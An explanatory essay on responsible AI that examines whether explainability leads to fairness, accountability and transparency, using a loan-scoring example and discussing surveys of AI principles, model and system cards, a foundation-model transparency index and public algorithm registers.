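# Responsible AI: how explainability, fairness, accountability and transparency relate to one another

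## What responsible AI means and where its four properties come from

Responsible AI is the aim of building and using artificial intelligence so that it meets stated ethical requirements. Companies, governments and professional bodies have drawn up many lists of these requirements, in which four properties recur: explainability, fairness, accountability and transparency. People often treat the four as a package, but this is disputed. In an influential survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that making AI explainable leads to the other three, and so to responsible AI. Critics hold that nobody has established how explainability would do this, and that responsible AI remains an aspiration.

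Much of the dispute concerns predictive models, which are programs that use what is already known about a person to estimate something unknown, such as whether she will repay a loan.

### How a predictive model works

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The groups might be men and women, or two ethnic groups. Group membership is a protected attribute, meaning that law or ethics forbids unjustified distinctions based on it. In group A, 300 applicants would repay a loan, compared with 200 in group B. A group's base rate is the share of the group that truly has the outcome in question, so the base rates here are 60% and 40%. The example doesn't specify why they differ, but lower wages, worse loan terms or past discrimination could each produce the gap.

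The lender cannot tell in advance who the 500 good payers are, so it uses a model trained on records of past loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower, such as income and missed payments (the inputs, or features), and whether the loan was repaid (the label). Training is a search for a formula that reproduces the labels from the inputs as closely as possible. A training program typically starts with arbitrary numbers in the formula, compares the formula's predictions with the labels, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. The developer then checks the result on past loans kept out of the training data, because a formula can fit the old cases very well and still do badly on new ones.

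In a simple model the formula is a weighted sum. Suppose training has produced this one:

s = −1 + 0.5 × (income in units of £10,000) − 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year)

The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), then turns s into a probability of repayment between 0 and 1. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has missed one payment gets s = 0.2, so p is about 0.55. Without the missed payment, she would have s = 1 and p would be about 0.73. The model supplies only this probability, so the lender must choose a cut-off, and if it chooses 0.6 it refuses her. Unless the model is perfect, the lender will make two kinds of mistake wherever it puts the cut-off, lending to some people who do not repay and refusing some who would have.

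A model learns whatever patterns the file contains, including unwelcome ones. Leaving out the protected attribute does not reliably remove that information, because another input can serve as a proxy for it, as when a postcode carries a good deal of information about ethnicity. The file is also incomplete, because a lender finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but never whether those it refused would have. No real lender therefore has the figures of 300 and 200 used in the example.

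The formula above is an interpretable model because anyone with a calculator can check it. Many models in use are too complex for that. A neural network may pass an application through millions of weights, and it is a black box because someone who read them all still could not follow how the application led to the score. A simple model can also be a black box if it is secret, as when a vendor sells a formula as short as the one above but refuses to show it to anybody. The two problems need different remedies, since publishing a huge network's weights leaves it about as hard to follow as before, and techniques for simplifying models cannot reveal a secret formula.

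The developer, often a software firm, builds the model. The deployer, in this case the lender, uses it. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a standard agreed among the mostly wealthy countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), calls those who play an active part in a system's life "AI actors", a term that covers the developer and the lender. The applicant is only a "stakeholder", someone the system affects, and the duties in the text fall mainly on the actors.

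Regulators already take an interest in lending. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act counts credit scoring that could deny people loans among its high-risk uses. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has written a framework for examiners who inspect banks' AI, including AI used in credit decisions. The OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to stop saying AI, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). Of the four properties, only accountability and transparency appear in the titles of the framework's sixteen components, each in one title.

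### From a workshop to an intergovernmental standard

Three of the four words came together in the title of Hardt and Barocas's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a workshop held on 12 December 2014 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The impetus was partly political. Earlier that year President Obama had ordered a review of "big data", and the resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally and that an "impenetrable set of algorithms" threatened people's autonomy. In the workshop's NeurIPS abstract, the organisers turned these concerns into technical questions: how a model can stay accurate while shedding discriminatory bias, which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful, and whether a model would still predict well if the people it assesses knew what information it used. Explainability was not in the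 title, but the organisers also asked how to design models that are expressive yet easy to interpret.

The workshop grew into a conference, now called ACM FAccT. It first met as FAT* on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, with 17 peer-reviewed papers on the programme and more than 450 people expected. Its two best-paper prizes give some idea of the range of work. One went to a mathematical study of how much accuracy a model loses when it is required to be fair, and the other to a case study of an algorithm that helped staff screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing, in 2019 and took its present name just after the 2020 meeting.

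Meanwhile, many kinds of organisations had begun to publish principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. No theme appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

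These counts are less precise than they look. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability under transparency and accountability under responsibility, so two of the four properties have no count of their own. The same word also had different meanings across documents. Transparency required publishing source code in some, stating a system's limitations in others, and disclosing who was responsible for the system in others still. These differences partly reflected the interests of the organisations involved. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Later surveys covered more documents. The Council of Europe (2020), a European human rights organisation separate from the EU, reviewed 116 and again found no principle common to all. It found agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement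 about what to do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 documents.

A High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text the following April. The guidelines contain seven requirements, including transparency, accountability, and fairness (together with diversity and non-discrimination). Explainability is part of transparency, not a separate requirement. It requires someone to explain AI systems and their decisions in a manner suited to the person concerned.

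A month later, on 22 May 2019, the OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and in June the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from it. The standard is not legally binding. One of its five principles covers both transparency and explainability. Under it, AI actors should give easily understood information about the factors or logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". Fairness is part of a principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Accountability has its own principle, which a revision in May 2024 expanded by moving into it the passages on traceability (keeping records of data, processes and decisions) and risk management.

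The voluntary US counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) goes further than the other two documents in relating the properties to one another. It states that accountability "presupposes" transparency. It also distinguishes transparency, which covers what happened in the system, from explainability, which covers how the system reached its decision, and interpretability, which covers why it did so and what the output means to the user. (Explainability in the wider sense covers both the how and the why.) NIST is now revising the framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The 2023 text explains fairness partly as a concern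 for equity, so that passage may change.

The borders between the properties are not fixed, so two organisations that both endorse accountability can be committing to different things. Contestability, for example, is the practical ability of a refused applicant to challenge the decision and have someone review it. Jobin and colleagues classed challenge and redress under justice and fairness, while the European Commission guidelines put redress under accountability. The OECD text places the information a person needs to challenge an output under transparency and explainability.

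### "Responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy"

Like the nouns, the adjectives "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy" are used loosely, and in everyday use they are nearly interchangeable. Jobin and colleagues, for example, included documents with "responsible AI" in their titles, such as the Montréal Declaration and the frameworks of the consultancies PwC and Accenture, in a survey of "ethical AI". Official texts distinguish the terms more carefully. The European Commission's expert group treats "trustworthy" as the broadest, since trustworthy AI must be lawful and robust as well as ethical.

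The OECD's phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" applies "trustworthy" to the systems and "responsible" to the people who look after them. NIST similarly lists the characteristics of trustworthy systems and uses "responsible" mainly for practices, including the professional responsibility of those who design and deploy AI. This distinction makes sense because a lender can use the same model responsibly or irresponsibly, for example by checking its errors every month or by never checking them.

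Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also distinguish responsible AI from trustworthy AI, but in a different way. In their usage, trustworthy AI is a broad programme that includes technical requirements such as explainability, robustness and algorithmic fairness. Responsible AI concerns ethical and legal use, and a responsible AI system is one that ensures auditability and accountability throughout its design, development and use, according to the rules of its field. This definition makes it trivially true that responsible AI is accountable. The broader meaning of responsible AI, an aim that usually includes all four properties, leaves open how those properties are connected, and most of the argument is about that connection.

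### The four properties defined

With usage so loose, the argument needs definitions that keep the four apart. It also helps to ask what each is a property of.

| Property | Working definition | What it is a property of |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The capacity of a system, or of a method applied to it, to give a particular audience understandable reasons for how it works or why it gave an output | A model, relative to an audience |
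| Fairness | The absence of unjustified disadvantage to people or groups, either in outcomes or in the way decisions are reached | Outcomes or procedures |
| Transparency | The availability of information about a system, its data, its makers and its use to people outside the team that built it | A system and its makers |
| Accountability | A relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum (such as a court, regulator, auditor or parliament) that can question it, judge it and impose consequences | People and institutions |

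Of the four properties, only explainability is mainly technical. An engineer can increase it by replacing a neural network with a short formula, or by adding a method that identifies the inputs that most affected a given score. But explainability also depends on the audience, since a list of weights that satisfies a lender's statistician may be meaningless to the applicant. NIST goes further and treats all its characteristics, including explainability, as attributes of the technology and its social setting together.

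For the other three properties, engineering is at most part of the work. To assess fairness, a program can count how many applicants the lender refuses in each group and, if someone supplies the figures, how many of those would have repaid. It cannot establish which differences between groups are unjustified, because that is a moral and legal question. Transparency depends on what the lender and its supplier choose or are required to disclose. Accountability depends on whether anyone can make the lender answer for a refusal and bear the consequences.

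Under these definitions, a system can also have some of the properties without the others. Suppose the lender publishes its two-input formula, its cut-off and its training data. The system is then about as transparent as a system can be, and its model is easy to explain. It might still refuse many people in group B who would have repaid, and if no court or regulator has power over the lender, nobody can make the lender justify those refusals. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily fair, but adds that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is fair.

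## The argument that explainable AI leads to responsible AI

The usual source for this argument is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019). They reviewed about 400 publications on making machine-learning models understandable, and then considered what this work could do for responsible AI. They define an AI system as explainable to a particular audience if it gives that audience "details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

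Early in their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that interpretability "helps ensure impartiality in decision-making", because people who can follow a model can detect and correct bias in its training data. Later they describe explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness". They place it at the core of responsible AI, alongside fairness and accountability, and conclude that it is central to securing the other principles. However, they state firmly that explainable AI "does not suffice on its own".

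In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) draw six pillars of responsible AI from 18 frameworks written by academics, governments and companies: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. They treat explainability as the foundation of all six, whereas earlier writers had often counted it as another pillar, and they conclude that responsible AI could not exist without it.

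Del Ser and Herrera, who co-wrote the first survey, have since moved away from its position. They also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, which defines a responsible AI system without mentioning explainability.

### The evidence in the two surveys

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues support the link between explainability and fairness partly by citing a review of 32 sets of AI principles. Of the 28 sets that included explainability, 26 also mentioned fairness. This shows that organisations want both properties, but not that one produces the other.

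They also cite several tools, including one that displays a model's bias in charts and another that produces readable if-then rules while reducing bias in predictions of reoffending. They list *Fairwashing* (2019), by Aïvodji and colleagues, among the work that pursues fairness through explanation, but they describe it as showing that explanation methods can "forge fairer explanations from truly unfair black-box models". A lender could use such a method to make a discriminatory model look fair.

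For accountability, the survey offers two sentences of argument and no study. It argues that explanations can help auditors and regulators understand a system, and that explainability, because it is connected with fairness, can also help people minimise and report harm. The second point is only as strong as the link to fairness. The survey takes its account of accountability from the European Commission guidelines, which also require redress for people whom a system harms, but it does not connect explainability with redress.

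Baker and Xiang illustrate the link between explainability and fairness with a home loan. Suppose a lender applies LIME or SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and finds that gender contributed most to a refusal. The lender has then found a bias that it must correct. They also cite four papers. In one, LIME showed that models predicting whether young offenders will reoffend relied heavily on fixed traits such as sex and nationality. Another describes how to audit medical diagnosis systems. A third presents a loan-decision tool that lets users mark decisions as unfair and adjust the weights. The fourth presents a program that traces a model's bias to particular groups of training records.

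This is better evidence than shared mentions, because the researchers built and ran systems. But the findings did not come from explanations alone. In the reoffending study, comparing error rates showed that the models wrongly flagged men and foreigners more often, and that comparison does not require LIME. The medical framework also measures disparities between groups before explaining individual errors.

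Baker and Xiang's evidence on accountability consists of three proposals: a procedure for explaining complex credit-scoring models to regulators, a set of tools for working out why a self-driving car caused a collision, and a system that shows doctors similar chest X-rays beside its prediction that a Covid patient will need oxygen. They report no case in which a regulator, court or hospital used such an explanation to hold anyone to account. Their definition of accountability, ensuring that "a model can justify its decisions", makes this gap easy to miss, because a good explanation would largely satisfy it. But if accountability is a relation between an organisation and a forum with power over it, an explanation provides at most some material for the forum to examine.

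### The argument in five premises

Neither survey sets out its reasoning step by step, but both need something like this:

1. Opacity is what stops people from detecting and correcting the wrongs that AI systems do.
2. Explanation methods give people a true and understandable account of the model.
3. That account reveals unfairness.
4. People who see the account decide more fairly.
5. The account also lets people assign responsibility and enforce it.

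Therefore, explainable AI yields responsible AI.

Suppose a lender's neural network turns down many women who would have repaid, and nobody can see why. The lender runs SHAP, which reports that sex, or a proxy for it, lowered the women's scores. A loan officer who sees the report overrules the refusals. A court later uses the same report to find that the lender discriminated, and orders the lender to pay compensation. The argument holds if every step works, but SHAP might misreport what the network did, the officer might ignore the report, or the women might never get to court.

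The audience for an explanation also changes from one step of the argument to the next. A developer reads the SHAP report to find a fault, a loan officer reads it to decide a case, and a judge reads it to settle who is liable. By Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' own definition, an explanation that works for one of these people need not work for the others. In practice the audience is mostly engineers. Jessica Newman's *Explainability won't save AI*, published by Brookings, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explainable AI. Most used it internally, as a "sanity check" on their models, and found it hard to give explanations to the people who used their systems.

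Other writers have defended single premises. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates premises 1 and 5, arguing that without explainability an AI system is difficult to audit or improve, and that after an accident somebody must be able to trace its reasoning to assign responsibility. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give premise 5 a philosophical basis. They argue that people are responsible for a decision only if they know enough about what they are doing, so someone who bases a decision on an AI system's output needs an explanation of that output. Premise 5 also has opponents, and *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) objects that explainability and accountability conflict in such algorithms.

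### Sufficient, necessary or helpful

The conclusion that explainable AI "yields" responsible AI can mean three things. Explainability might be sufficient, so that any explainable system is responsible. It might be necessary, so that no system can be responsible without it. Or it might only make responsible AI more likely.

Explainability is not sufficient for responsible AI, because an algorithm can be easy to understand and still be unjust. In 2020, students in England received exam grades from a simple algorithm that gave weight to their schools' past results, which, as Newman points out, favoured rich schools. Students who learned how the algorithm worked were outraged and knew what to object to, and protests followed around the country.

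Baker and Xiang hold that explainability is necessary for responsible AI, but their own paper contains a counterexample. They report that commercial facial recognition systems make more errors when identifying women and people from ethnic minorities than when identifying light-skinned men. A researcher can find a gap like this without explaining any output, by feeding a system photographs of known people and counting the errors in each group. The same kind of audit would work on a lender with 300 good payers in group A and 200 in group B. If the lender refuses 30 of the 300 and 60 of the 200, it turns away 10% of the good payers in group A and 30% in group B, and an auditor can calculate those rates without knowing the lender's formula.

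Developers can reduce bias, as well as detect it, without explanations. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues themselves list methods for doing so, such as reweighting the training data, training a model so that its outputs carry less information about a protected attribute, and setting different cut-offs for different groups. The philosopher Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias and that the methods for reducing it do not depend on an explainable model. Buijsman (2026) discusses her argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

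The claim that explainability helps is consistent with both counterexamples, but it still needs proof. It is a causal claim, so its defenders have to compare people who have explanations with similar people who do not. For example, an experimenter could give two groups of auditors the same biased lending model and its error rates, but give only one group explanations. If explanations help, that group should find more real faults without raising more false alarms. Even then, the result would hold only for that kind of explanation and that audience. The benefit would also have to outweigh any harm that explanations do elsewhere, such as reassuring people about a model they should not trust.

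### Critics and a defender

Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, calls explainability "undeniably pivotal" but argues that no well-established mechanism links it to the other aims of responsible AI. Pi notes that explanation methods used for fairness often check whether a model uses features tied to a protected attribute. This resembles the old strategy of "fairness through unawareness", in which developers remove the attribute and hope that the bias goes with it. Explanations can also weaken privacy, because attackers can learn more from them than from a model's predictions alone. As for contestability, scholars agree that people need information to challenge a decision but have not settled how much or what kind is enough. Pi's paper is a short review with no experiment of its own, so it shows that the link was unproven in 2023 but leaves open whether it could be proved.

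In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue that explanations for the people affected by a decision may do more harm than good. They first identify four reasons why the law asks decision makers to explain their decisions: giving reasons leads to better and more just decisions, helps people exercise their right to challenge a decision, respects the autonomy of everyone involved, and strengthens the decision maker's authority.

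The first of these works by influencing a human mind. A judge who knows that she must write down her reasons thinks more slowly and avoids conclusions she could not defend. This does not happen in a model, and an explanation that another program generates afterwards cannot improve an output that already exists. The authors also think automated explanations do little for people's right to challenge decisions, because a chart of feature scores is not a reason in the legal sense, and the organisation that supplies it often has an interest in defending the decision. They also doubt that a machine can acknowledge anybody's autonomy. The remaining one is authority, which automated explanations strengthen very well. People comply more readily when a computer gives them a justification, even an empty one, and language models can write convincing reasons for wrong answers.

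The weak point in this case is the claim about better decisions. A lender that expects to explain every refusal may choose a simpler model, or drop an input it would be embarrassed to defend. Having to explain decisions would then influence the people who build and deploy the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but suspect the effect is small, though they do not measure it. They also admit they offer no alternative. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) proposes one, which is to ask whether good reasons support a model's decisions, whatever actually produced them. On this view, people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

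Buijsman defends explainability against critics who think accuracy is enough. One of them, the ethicist Alex John London, points out that doctors have often lacked a theory of why their treatments work, and warns that patients will suffer if hospitals prefer explainable systems to more accurate ones. Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person makes the final choice. In one study, participants correctly judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive 55.5% of the time without AI help and 53.9% of the time with advice from an 86% accurate system. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

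These results show that people can fail to benefit from good advice, but not that opacity is the reason, because the comparisons varied whether people received advice or how accurate it was. A third study tested the effect of opacity more directly. Participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. However, people can check an explanation of a puzzle step by step, which they can rarely do with a list of feature scores. Buijsman concedes that in several experiments such scores and counterfactual explanations improved people's decisions little or not at all, and he concludes that current methods do not yet make systems understandable.

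His own recommendation is that people must be able to explain the final decision, which does not require explainable models. One health insurer used an AI system to approve claims that scored above a threshold and sent all the others to an employee, who assessed them without AI advice. An employee could therefore give reasons to every claimant who was refused, however opaque the system was.

### Testing premise 1

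According to premise 1, opacity stops people from detecting and correcting wrongs. This is not always true of differences between groups, as the facial recognition audits show. To measure these differences, an auditor needs the system's outputs, the correct answers and each person's group. A lender lacks the correct answers for the applicants it refused, and no explanation method can supply them. But explanations might be useful in this case, because if a model gives great weight to postcode, an auditor has something to investigate even when the error rates are unknown.

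Opacity is a greater obstacle when one person wants to challenge one decision, because error rates for a whole group do not show an applicant whether the lender misjudged her. If her file wrongly lists a missed payment, she needs to see the file, and the model's complexity does not matter. But if the facts are right and the model has weighed them badly, she needs to know how it weighed them. Buijsman sees no good alternative to explainability for objections of this kind, and premise 1 is strongest here. Even so, an organisation can avoid the problem by having a person decide such cases afresh, as the insurer did.

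Opacity can also make faults harder to repair. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess the cause, but the causes of subtler errors are harder to guess. An explanation might point engineers to the cause, though they would still have few ways to fix it apart from retraining the model on different data. Researchers have begun to find and alter the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour, but Buijsman notes that such changes can have unintended effects.

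Some problems also persist even though people understand them well. Baker and Xiang describe recommendation systems that keep showing users content that confirms their existing views. Researchers have found that more balanced recommendations easily solve this problem, yet not all platforms have adopted them. The remaining companies need a reason to act, or somebody with the power to make them.

Premise 1 is therefore true only in a weaker form. Opacity is one obstacle among several, and it matters most when a model's input data about a person are right but its output is bad. With this weaker premise, the argument can show at most that explainability helps, and only if the other four premises hold.

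## Transparency: what is disclosed, and to whom

A model can be opaque because it is too complex to follow, because its owner keeps it secret, or because the people it affects do not know it exists. "Transparency" can mean fixing any of these problems, so two people who demand it may want different things.

In much explainability research, including the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, a transparent model is one that people can understand without further help, such as the lender's two-input formula. "Interpretable" is a clearer word for this, because a formula can be easy to understand and still be secret. In policy documents, transparency usually means disclosure: an organisation tells outsiders what data it used, how the system performed in tests and what the system is for. It can also mean notice, or telling people that an automated system is involved. If transparency means information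 available to outsiders, it includes disclosure and notice but not simplicity.

A lender can offer one kind of transparency without the others. It might use a simple formula with two inputs, but refuse to publish it and tell applicants that its staff made the decision. It might buy a neural network whose developer has published the training data and test results, but tell no one that it uses the network. Or it might state in each refusal letter that software scored the application, but disclose nothing else.

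Even full disclosure can leave individual decisions unexplained. Suppose the lender publishes its neural network's weights, training data, cut-off and error rates, and tells every applicant about them. A woman it refuses could read all of this and still not learn why, because the network remains a black box. Conversely, the lender could tell her that it refused her application because of a missed payment, while keeping its data and error rates secret. She would then have an explanation, which may or may not be true, from a system that is barely transparent.

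### Datasheets, cards and registers

Much disclosure takes the form of standard documents, such as the datasheet, which describes a dataset. Gebru and colleagues, in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet of specifications. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, what uses it is suited to and who maintains it. A datasheet for the lender's file should state that it covers only people who received loans, which a developer who bought the file might not guess.

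A model card is a short document that describes a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that it cover the model's version, its intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, its data and its test results, with separate results for different groups of people. The separate results matter because an average can hide differences between groups. The lender that turns away 10% of the good payers in group A and 30% in group B could truthfully report an overall rate of 18%.

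Readers may need some expertise to understand even a single line of a model card. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's model card, which puts the greenhouse gas emissions from training at 1,999 tons and, a sentence later, at zero. The higher figure counts emissions from the local power grids, while the lower one credits Meta for the clean energy it buys. Both can be correct, but a reader who does not know the two accounting methods could take either figure as the full answer.

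AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their new models. These are usually much longer than model cards, and they cover the product as people will use it, including the safeguards around the model. A large part of a system card reports tests for dangerous behaviour, such as help with cyberattacks, and what the laboratory did about the results. Much less of it covers how the laboratory made the model. Wan and colleagues, who score companies on everything they disclose, gave both OpenAI and Anthropic 60% of the available points for information about risks and 80% for information about safeguards built into the model, but none for information about the properties of their training data or the computing power they used.

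A public algorithm register briefly describes many systems. Governments run most registers, so a private lender's model would not normally appear in one. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first registers in September 2020 and that a 2024 count found 69 active ones worldwide. The Dutch national standard for register entries has sections on general information, responsible use and functioning, but no separate field for training data. The standard shared by a network of European cities requires a description of the training data and has an optional field for biases in it. Neither standard has a place to attach a model card or datasheet.

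Canada released its federal register in November 2025. One entry is for SSAName3, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. According to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), SSAName3 draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, and its entry describes the tool as working across datasets "so they are properly indexed, identified, scored, and ranked". The register also has fields for a system's users, developer, status and expected results. A traveller can therefore learn from the register that the tool exists and roughly what it does, but not how to challenge it, because there is no field for appeals.

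### How much AI companies disclose

The index by Wan and colleagues covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its third edition, published in December 2025, assessed 13 companies' flagship models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

The researchers use 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 concern what went into the model, such as the size of the training data; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and whether the company protects whistleblowers. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public material, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by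 discussion. The companies could then make corrections or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

A company earns a point for disclosing its conduct, whether or not that conduct is good. For some indicators, it can also earn the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who prepared the reports | Average score | Highest score |
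|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for Midjourney and xAI, to 95, for IBM. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models, averaging 9.2 of the 34 available points. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap inflates a model's test scores.

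The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 partly reflects changes to the index. The researchers made the criteria stricter, and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. They also added four companies that all scored badly, without which the average would have been about 49. But some of the fall reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page.

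Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee transparency either. Companies that did so scored higher on average, but DeepSeek got only 32 and Alibaba 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. People who run these models therefore cannot check what the developers trained them on.

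### How complete the registers are

An OECD survey found that 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only three reported a mandatory list of uses. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites that survey and compares 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries, sorting the information in them into 23 kinds. Every register listed the system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Only the US inventory had a field for appeals, and only the US and Dutch ones had a field for risks.

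Inventories may also leave fields empty. The US inventory had fields for 21 of the 23 kinds of information, the most of any, but on average agencies had filled in only 54.9% of the fields. Argentina's had five, all complete. A fair comparison therefore needs both the number of fields and the share filled in.

Registers also don't show how many systems a government has. Das and Guha compared the 1,507 records in the Dutch national register with 168 Dutch records in a Europe-wide collection, and could confirm only nine matches. They may have missed some because a system's name can differ between lists, but the overlap is so small that neither list can be close to complete. In Canada, 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register. A study by Nieuwenhuizen (2024), which Peljto and colleagues review, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

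The early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers deliberately left out sensitive uses such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Other omissions follow from how a register defines AI. Peljto and colleagues note that European Commission guidelines give logistic regression as an example of a technique that is not AI. The lender's two-input formula is a logistic regression, so a state-owned bank might be able to use it to refuse loans without ever listing it in a register that uses this definition.

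Making disclosure compulsory helps only to a limited extent. Australian federal bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that, a year later, researchers found the statements hard to locate and very uneven. They found no statement for 30 bodies that might fall under the policy, although the agency in charge considered those bodies exempt. The United Kingdom has done better, judged by its own target. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, reports that the government met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every departmental tool that the rules covered in March of that year. The target excluded the departments' associated public bodies, however. Das and Guha's comparison also found British records almost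 fully complete.

### Seeing a system and governing it

Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that even complete disclosure would not be enough. Calls for transparency, they say, assume that observing a system produces knowledge and that this knowledge makes it possible to govern the system. They list ten limitations of this ideal, several of which undermine different steps in that reasoning.

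People may be able to inspect a system without understanding it. An organisation can hide the important page among thousands of others. Even complete access may not help. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could not say precisely where the fault was. Systems also change, so the model in use next month may behave differently from the one that was published.

People who understand a system may still be unable to control it. Exposure works on organisations that fear shame or punishment, but some have little reason to fear either. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, which an applicant with one refused loan is badly placed to do. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make the related point in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience able to examine it.

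Ananny and Crawford's deeper objection is to the idea of looking inside an algorithmic system. They want to look across it, because they see it as made up of people, rules and institutions as well as code. The lender's formula, for example, does not show whether loan officers overrule it, or for whom. The Canadian register has the same gap. Das and colleagues found that its entries describe technical capabilities and hoped-for efficiency, but rarely explain how officials learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure.

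The usual reply is that outside scrutiny requires disclosure, even if disclosure guarantees nothing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a municipal register, warns that merely declaring that a risk assessment exists may give the public a false sense of security. But it also calls such instruments an important step, because ombudsmen, researchers and civil society groups can use them to find weaknesses. For example, the Canadian study could analyse what 409 entries left out only because the government had published them.

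This reply is consistent with Ananny and Crawford's argument, but it is too broad. The facial recognition audits, for example, needed no documents from the developers. Outsiders do need to know that a system exists and to have some way to test it or obtain its results. They can learn from a register that a system exists, but few registers provide a way to test it.

Disclosure may also affect the people who have to write it. Nieuwenhuizen found that oversight bodies and watchdogs got little use from Dutch register entries, only 5% of which included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. But filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". If she is right, a register can improve decisions even when its readers never examine them, although it does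 not make anyone accountable for bad ones.

### The costs of disclosure

Disclosure can harm the people in the data. Publishing the lender's training file would reveal the incomes and missed payments of thousands of past borrowers. Even with names removed, a neighbour or employer might recognise someone. A datasheet avoids most of this risk because it describes the file without reproducing it.

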